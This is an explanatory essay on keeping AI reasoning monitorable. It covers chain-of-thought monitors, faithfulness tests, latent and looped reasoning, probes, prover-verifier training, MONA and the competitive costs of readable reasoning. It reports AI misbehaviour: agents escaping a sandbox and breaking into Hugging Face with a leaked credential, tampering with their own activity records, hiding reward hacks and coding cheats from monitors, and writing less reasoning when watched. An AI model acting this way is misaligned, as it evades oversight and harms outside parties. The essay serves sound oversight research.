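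A monitor with a good score may still not be useful if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose agents complete a million jobs and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad jobs and clears 99 percent of the good ones will flag 90 bad jobs and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Korbak and colleagues give an example where many false alarms could be acceptable, in which the software responds to a flag by having the agent try again, but they would not be acceptable if a nurse had to investigate each one. Readable reasoning can also help with false alarms, since a reviewer who sees why the agent cancelled a referral can dismiss one faster than a reviewer who sees only the cancellation.

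An incident in July 2026 shows what the notes can add. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." It then mentioned the risk, and after that the goal. Another wrote that its task did not extend to the real Hugging Face and paused until a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

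OpenAI's ordinary security tools had produced warnings, but these were harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a tool detected agents scanning the company's research network on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the same hacking evaluation, where some strange behaviour was expected, and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has since said that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to better catch the kinds of behaviour involved.

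### Notes that leave out the real reason

The monitor in these examples can use what a model writes only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Researchers often test this faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

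OpenAI's evaluations adapt the hint test to measure whether a monitor can work out from the model's notes that it used a hint, even if the model never admits it. An overseer can therefore get some use from a chain of thought that is not fully faithful. The booking agent might never write that it is gaming the average, but if it calculates in its notes how far each cancellation would lower the average, that is a strong clue.

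OpenAI also questioned models after they had answered, for example by asking whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". The models wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors did better when they saw both the new chain of thought and the reply, but improved less when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in their chains of thought. This gives an overseer good reason to prefer a model's chain of thought to the explanation it writes for the reader, even on the same question.

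Another test changes the notes. Suppose a model working out a child's dose of a drug writes that the child weighs 20 kilograms, that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and that the answer is 300 milligrams. Researchers change the weight in the notes to 30 kilograms and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 450, it was using the number in the text. If it still answers 300, it may have done the calculation internally, without relying on the notes. But it may also have looked back at the question and corrected the weight, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. Korbak and colleagues suggest comparing such results with what researchers find when they look inside the model.

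Measures that are easier to run look only at the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade a chain of thought for legibility and for *coverage*, roughly whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Low grades are a useful warning, because nobody can monitor a chain of thought that turns into gibberish or skips most of the steps. But high grades do not show that the model relied on what it wrote. Claude's unfaithful account of how it adds would presumably have earned high grades for both legibility and coverage.

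Developers can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If they reward the model for reasoning that looks harmless, it can continue to misbehave without showing it in the reasoning.

Suspicious notes are therefore a good reason to investigate, whatever the task, but how much clean notes prove depends on whether the model could have misbehaved without writing anything down. Suppose agents misbehave in 1 job in 100, and honest agents always produce clean notes. If misbehaving is so hard that agents who do it produce clean notes only 5 percent of the time, clean notes reduce the chance of misbehaviour to about 1 in 2,000. If it is easy enough that they produce clean notes 80 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 125.

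### More work without writing

For most of 2025 and into 2026, the evidence on whether models could keep things out of their reasoning was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little *controllability*, the ability to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI called this reassuring, because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will struggle to mislead someone who reads it. In evaluations in December 2025, OpenAI had also found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably make models harder to monitor.

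By November OpenAI was less optimistic, and expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase controllability. It also found that some changes to a model's design increase its ability to solve problems without writing, as does lower *perplexity*, which means that the model predicts text better before any further training. OpenAI calls controllability and this ability imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability itself.

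The finding about perplexity suggests that avoiding unusual designs may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. Developers have always tried to make models better at predicting text. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence that improvements in prediction consistently accompany a greater ability to work without written reasoning. If that is right, ordinary progress weakens the necessity argument even if nobody sets out to hide anything. For this reason, draganover asks leading developers to publish how prediction and this ability are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

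The most recent outside evidence comes from AISI, which tests leading models before their release. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student an estimated 6 minutes or so at most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take an estimated 40 minutes or so, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

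A separate group got a similar result from a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the longest tasks the model completes at least half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The uncertainty range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

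These figures come from competition problems, which are self-contained, so they do not show that a model could plan a crime without writing out its reasoning, even one that would take a person 40 minutes to plan. An agent in a hospital has to look things up, wait for replies and react to what it finds, and each of these steps leaves some trace. But models can do increasingly hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and many decisions that would worry hospital staff take a person much less than 40 minutes.

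Controllability has also increased. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had great difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when explicitly instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Some models also consider in their reasoning whether they are being evaluated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. The overseer learned this by reading the reasoning, which is one of the uses Korbak and colleagues had described. But an overseer learns less about ordinary behaviour from a test if the model suspects that it is being tested, and even less if it writes differently when it knows someone is reading. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning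 when told that a monitor was reading it.

Like AISI, developers have found that their models are becoming harder to monitor. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline for Astra. Monitoring can still work, though. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, they still discussed it openly in their written reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

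### Reasons relied on and reasons displayed

An overseer gains most from written reasoning when the model cannot do the task without it. Once a model can do the task internally, its written reasoning becomes more like the paragraph the hospital could have added to each flagged scan. Oversight is therefore a much stronger argument for requiring AI systems to *rely* on readable reasons than for requiring them to display some.

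A developer could meet a rule that a model must display reasons by having it write an explanation after every action, but to meet a rule that the model must rely on those reasons, the developer would have to test what the model can do when it isn't allowed to write. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for such tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument depends on a monitor reading the model's written reasoning, developers must also show that the model could not cause a catastrophe using only the computation it can do between one word and the next.

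The hospital could test its booking agent in the same way. Before giving the agent access to real referrals, engineers would run it on a copy of the booking system in which cancelling genuine referrals lowers the average wait, both with and without letting it write out its reasoning. If the agent often found this trick with written notes but never without them, a monitor that read the notes would have a good chance of catching it. If it found the trick just as often without notes, the hospital would need a protection that doesn't depend on them, such as requiring staff to approve each cancellation. Engineers would have to repeat the test with each new model because the result might change.

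### Reading the model's internal numbers

Overseers might detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down by looking inside the model, because all of its reasoning passes through its internal activations. Anthropic's researchers found Claude's unwritten step from Dallas to Texas this way.

The method was far too slow for overseeing an agent. A faster approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers and estimates whether something specific is present, such as an intention to deceive. A trained probe can run on every word the model processes. But engineers have to know in advance what they are looking for and have examples of it to train the probe on. A monitor reading the booking agent's notes could notice a scheme that nobody had anticipated, because the notes describe it. A probe for deception might miss the scheme if the agent regarded cancelling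 referrals as a sensible way to lower the average.

Like any other classifier, a probe may also rely on a shortcut, such as a hostile tone in the training examples of deception. Even if it correctly detects an idea, the model may not be acting on that idea. For example, a model asked to spot fraud in hospital invoices has to represent fraud without committing it. Engineers could test whether the idea affects a decision by altering it inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas, but they would need a separate test for each kind of decision. Further training might also change how the model represents the idea, and they would then have to retrain the probe.

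Some internal distinctions may have no human equivalent, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest. An overseer could find that one of them tends to be active before an agent does something harmful, and use it as an alarm. That would be valuable, but the overseer would be judging the agent by an unexplained pattern, just as the hospital judges a scan by an unexplained texture, so the alarm would need the same kind of testing under new conditions.

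These methods are not yet reliable enough to replace the text. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that turning them into practical tools for overseeing agents would take further research breakthroughs. OpenAI describes reading the chain of thought and studying a model's internals as complementary, because each has blind spots. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine five sources of information for overseers, including chains of thought and internal activity. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention, and recommended investing in newer techniques as fallbacks.

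Researchers can use OpenAI's evaluations to find out when a fallback is good enough, because they can score monitors that read a model's internal numbers as well as monitors that read its text. The most informative cases would be those where a model misbehaves but writes little or nothing about it. A probe that caught only what the model's notes already revealed would make monitoring faster but would not protect overseers if the notes disappeared.

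## What does it cost to keep reasoning readable?

Probes and other ways of looking inside a model cannot yet replace its written reasoning, so developers have to decide how much to give up to keep that reasoning readable. They may lose accuracy, because a model's most effective reasoning is not always easy for a reader to check. They may also have to pay for longer text, or do without designs that let a model think more before it writes.

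### A game between provers and a verifier

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to write clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem several times, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Contractors had 45 seconds to check each solution. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

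The researchers then trained the model in a game. A large model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, estimates whether it is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it plays a helpful role, and of wrong solutions when it plays a sneaky one. Training alternates between the two models. Each round adds the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in the next.

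The errors become subtler as the game goes on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave five times nine as 36. A later one wrongly made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, but all its multiplication was correct.

The aim of the game is a verifier v that meets two conditions for every problem x:

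- completeness: the helpful solution h(x) is correct, and v(x, h(x)) = 1
- soundness: if a sneaky solution s(x) is wrong, v(x, s(x)) = 0

Real models only approximate these. After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training. The prover also improved in accuracy, but only half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*.

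The result also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's compute worked well. One ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to read.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two. They trained one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver alone got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 percent. A single model trained in the original game reached only 22.3 percent. (Kim and Lee note that their version of the game gave that model no room to think before writing its proof, which may explain part of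 its poor score.)

So providing a checkable *justification* may involve almost no loss of accuracy, though the translator uses additional computing. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how it was found, but an overseer looking for signs of a bad plan would be reading an account that a different model wrote afterwards.

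### Whether weaker models can follow

Developers usually have a cheaper model read the reasoning, so it has to be clear to a model less capable than the one that wrote it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weaker models can use such reasoning. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and logic puzzles from 12 openly available models. They cut each piece off at many points, gave a small model the text before each cut, and recorded whether it could finish the problem correctly. The small model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points measures how much the reasoning helps a weaker reader.

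The table gives five of the 12 models. Rank 1 is the most helpful or the shortest.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

Across the 12 models Roytburg and colleagues tested, accuracy has a modest negative correlation (−0.39) with how much a model helps weaker ones. Their conclusion that the best-performing models help least fits GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, but not Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1. Helpfulness is more clearly linked to length, since the three most helpful models also write the longest reasoning. OpenReasoning-32B writes about eight times as much as the tersest model. Length is only part of the explanation, because the ranking stayed broadly similar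 after the researchers adjusted for it.

The test included only problems that all the large models had solved, so an overseer can learn little from it about reasoning at the limit of a model's ability. Finishing a solution is also a different task from finding a fault in one. In mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped weak models finish tended to be easier for weak monitors to verify, but the connection was weaker for factual questions.

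Reusing longer reasoning may recover some of its cost. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) examines the transfer of reasoning between models because a weak model that can reuse a strong model's reasoning reduces the need to run the strong one for every answer.

### Thinking without writing a word

A developer could avoid paying for long text by letting the model reason in its internal numbers. To write a word, a language model first computes an internal state h, a list of several thousand numbers. It turns h into a probability for every word it knows, picks one word w, and starts the next round of computing from w:

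written reasoning: h → w → next round starts from w

latent reasoning: h → next round starts from h

A model discards information when it picks a word. If it gives "tumour" a probability of 51 percent and "scar" 48 percent, then picks "tumour", its first layer receives only that word in the next step. Later layers can still use the earlier internal state. A state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the 17 or so that a word can carry, though a model uses only part of that capacity.

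In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in latent steps, feeding its internal state back in as input instead of writing each step out. On a logic test that required searching through linked, made-up facts, the model got 97.0 percent right with latent steps and 77.5 percent with written ones, and it needed fewer steps. A latent state can represent several possible paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. On grade-school mathematics, however, the model got only 34.1 percent right with latent steps, compared with 42.9 percent with written ones.

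Another approach keeps the words but does more computing before each one, by running some of the model's layers repeatedly. This is *recurrent depth*, and a model built this way is a *looped transformer*. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. It has two opening layers, four that it can loop, and two closing layers, so 32 loops give a depth of

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

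The looped model kept improving on some reasoning tests as the researchers added loops, up to the computing that an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model would use. Later that year, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues reported that their looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Ouro runs its layers four times, so the larger version does roughly as much computing per word as a 10-billion-parameter model, and its advantage is mostly that it needs less memory.

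These experiments show why a developer might want to use such designs, but the models were too small to establish how much a leading developer would lose by refusing to.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source familiar with the model's development said the technique was recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

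Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's but, as Hashim notes, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth therefore still rested on an unnamed source, while the limit on depth came from OpenAI itself.

Under this limit, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could perform at most 200 steps in a row between one written word and the next, which is far too few for a long plan. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design when it released the model, so outsiders cannot check the ratio or convert it into a number of layers. Depth also seems a poor guide to how well a model can solve problems without written working, because a doubling of depth is unlikely to explain why AISI found Astra so far ahead of earlier models at this.

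OpenAI did confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's account of its safety testing, which reports lower monitorability on the company's standard evaluations. Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. The lower scores don't show why monitorability fell, so they neither confirm nor refute the report about recurrent depth.

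In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "is progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable without written reasoning. Pachocki did not list a change of architecture as a cause. He called the problems "not necessarily insurmountable" and hoped to combine reading the text with monitoring the model's internal numbers.

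Hashim reports that the critics who want a line that no developer crosses see even a small step over it as "crossing the Rubicon". Their argument is about precedent. A factor of two may be harmless, but five doublings make a factor of 32, and a developer who accepts each doubling because it is small has no obvious place to stop. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that monitoring chains of thought will probably never be easier than it is now.

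It is hard to decide where to draw the line. A ban on loops would still allow an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, which can do as many unwritten steps as one that runs its layers twice. Supporters of a ban could answer that extra loops, unlike extra layers, do not take up memory, so they remove one of the practical limits on depth. That is a fair reason to watch loops closely. But a ban on loops would then be an indirect way to limit unwritten reasoning, and loops are only one source of it.

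### Why a ban on latent reasoning would not be enough

OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, used controllability and reasoning without text as proxies for monitorability. The table applies the study's findings to a ban on looped layers and fed-back states.

| Part of development | What it can increase | Would the ban prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that predicts text better | Reasoning without text | No |
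| Some changes of architecture | Reasoning without text | Only where they use loops or fed-back states |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | No |
| Training on text from other models | Controllability | No |

A developer could obey the ban and still produce a model harder to monitor than its last one. The hardest case is better prediction through ordinary pretraining. O'Keefe and Winter propose a rule against trading scrutability for capability, but if ordinary pretraining now makes models harder to read, that rule would restrict nearly all progress unless developers compensated. draganover notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

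The study's findings concern proxies, and developers may be able to offset the trends. Controllability varies between companies as well as over time. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models, and the leading ones followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models have more than OpenAI's. If weaker models can have more control, rising intelligence does not fully explain the differences, and training choices probably matter.

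### The price of leaving the notes alone

One such choice is whether to reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI has tried not to do. Pachocki says the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that the company would never come under pressure to make the reasoning presentable. A secondary aim was to stop others from training their models on it. The policy takes little computing, but it protected the reasoning for overseers by withholding it from the people who used the answers.

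Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google reports what happened without such a policy in a small training run, separate from any released model. In that run, training acted on the model's visible thoughts. At the start, the model's reasoning did not mention 11.2 percent of its *reward hacks*, which are answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring. By the end, it did not mention 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where training did not act on the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

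### Using a smaller model for longer

Another way to keep reasoning readable is to have models do more of it, because longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, suggests replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model can perform equally well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total.

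Suppose the hospital's booking agent runs on a large model that writes 1,000 words per job. A smaller model costs a quarter as much per word but needs 6,000 words to do the job equally well. If the hospital switched to the smaller model, it would pay 50 percent more per job and wait longer. In return, its monitor could see much more of how the agent decided which referrals to move.

This exchange works only when a smaller model can match a larger one by thinking longer. Smaller models fail at the hardest tasks even with plenty of time, so a developer has to use one of the largest models for those.

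### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to make the reasoning itself more useful. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor approves of its notes could teach it to fool that monitor, so they rewarded something that involves no monitor:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the task, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and H is uncertainty, as in the measure of concept bottleneck leakage. The difference measures how much the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. More information is better here, whereas leakage was a fault in a bottleneck.

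The researchers have the model attempt each task several times. They then calculate how much more likely each output is after its own notes than after the notes from the other attempts. If the booking agent cancels referrals on some attempts but always writes "I will review the waiting list", swapping the notes changes nothing and the reward is close to zero. If it writes "I will cancel the oldest referrals" only when it is about to cancel them, the reward is high.

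A model could also earn the reward with a private code, such as ending its notes with "carefully" whenever it meant to cancel. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model if training changes which outputs follow from given notes. They also focus training on the least informative notes, so that the model cannot raise its average by improving notes that were already clear.

In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. Another model graded the reasoning for completeness and readability, and the grade on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The table shows how far the new training reversed such losses and how much of the reduction in length remained.

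| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up about a fifth of the saving recovered over half of the loss. The trade-off was worse in mathematics.

Another experiment began with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a monitor, which caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The model also cheated on fewer tasks, down from 86.3 to 26.6 percent.

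The gains were less clear in a model that nobody had damaged first. On the science questions, the average reasoning of the original GPT-OSS-120B grew about 60 percent, from 71 to 115 sentences, with little demonstrated increase in how much the model relied on it. The share containing at least one passage that measurably changed the final answer rose from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, which could be due to chance. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the method works on stronger agents whose reasoning has become uninformative without anyone intending it.

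### Rewarding only what an overseer can endorse

If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers can try to keep a model's *plans* within what people understand. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in 2025, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything good that follows from it. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

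ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval of the step

The overseer approves a step based on whether it seems likely to lead to good results, without waiting to see what happens. Under ordinary training, the booking agent gets credit for cancelling 40 referrals when the average wait drops the next day. Under MONA, it gets credit only if the overseer thinks beforehand that cancelling them is a sensible step.

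In one of the researchers' experiments, a model wrote checks for software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training taught it to write weak checks that its own code would pass. With MONA it did not learn to do this, because the overseer did not approve weak checks when the model wrote them. MONA does not need a readable chain of thought, since the overseer judges the step itself.

Keeping reasoning readable means giving up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize in advance. A Go program trained this way would not be rewarded for a move whose value appeared only fifty moves later, unless its teacher could already see the point of it. The hospital would probably lose little in booking appointments, but the loss could be much larger in research, where an unfamiliar step may be the reason for using an AI at all. A comparison of computing bills would not show this loss.

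### When only some developers pay

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the burden, while much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI monitored those agents.

Suppose readable reasoning adds 20 percent to the cost of running a model. If every developer accepts that cost, prices rise, but no developer loses customers to a less careful rival. If only one does, its customers can get the same answers elsewhere for less, and most can't tell from the answers which model is easier to monitor. As customers leave, a smaller share of the world's AI work may end up under good oversight.

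Developers also have some incentive to keep reasoning readable. They use their own agents for research, and an agent they cannot monitor may sabotage that work or break into somebody else's computers. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck on AI progress, which would give even a selfish developer a reason to invest in some monitoring. But that developer would do only enough to protect itself, without accounting for the harm to everyone else.

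Secrecy makes the problem worse. If rivals believe that OpenAI has already given up readable reasoning for performance, they have less reason to protect their own, even if the belief is wrong. Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. Constantin also points out that under the EU's code of practice, developers file the reports that Pachocki and others recommended in 2025 with the EU's AI Office. These filings can reveal a decline in readability, but they don't compensate developers for avoiding one.

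Pachocki proposes sharing the burden. *An Alien Mind* calls for widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and for voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist. A developer with a comfortable lead is best placed to go first, since it can accept a 20 percent cost and still sell the strongest model. A developer slightly behind would fall further back by doing the same, and it has the most to gain from a technique that gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

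## Can people learn concepts that only machines have?

Another way to meet a requirement for recognizable reasons is to teach people the machine's concepts. If the hospital's doctors learned to see the texture and judge what it means, it would become a recognizable reason. The hospital could then use the program without restriction, so meeting the requirement would take training time but would not lead to missed tumours.

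The best evidence that people can do this comes from chess and Go, where superhuman programs can grade any move a student tries.

### Finding ideas inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal numbers for concepts that top human players lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a weighted combination of those numbers, and looked for combinations that would explain the program's plans.

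AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and comparing them. Let z⁺ₜ be its internal numbers at step t of the line it prefers, and z⁻ₜ its numbers at the same step of a line it rates as worse. A candidate concept is the list of weights v that solves

minimize Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The product v · z measures the concept's strength in a position, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the good plan as in the bad one. A list of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so it has to be excluded. Minimizing the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

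Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas the program learned late. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained the early version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

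The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept the concept if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters. "Novel" here means missing from recorded human play, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but reject it or rarely reach a position where it applies.

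### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
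|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With the larger error, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker.

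The study also had no control group. The student program learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions, but no grandmasters were given random positions to study. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange, complicated moves in general. They argue that players this experienced already look for such moves, and call the result a proof of concept.

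The grandmasters received no descriptions of the concepts, because the method doesn't produce any. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. The sacrifice works only because of the weakness that the pawn move created. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

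Afterwards the grandmasters could justify individual moves in ordinary chess terms, for example that a queen move stopped a knight and protected a pawn. Schut and colleagues admit that it is less clear what makes the positions examples of one concept. So the players got better at finding such moves without being able to state the general idea. A doctor trained on examples of the texture might likewise learn to spot it but be unable to tell a patient what it is.

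### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger but less controlled test. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, became famous because it looked so strange. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

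In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the chance of winning after the player's choice with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply once superhuman programs arrived.

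The researchers also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, measured by the chance of winning. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, and players were experimenting earlier in the game.

The players had probably learned something general, because memorizing the programs' moves can't easily explain two results. Shin and colleagues found similar improvement among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before.

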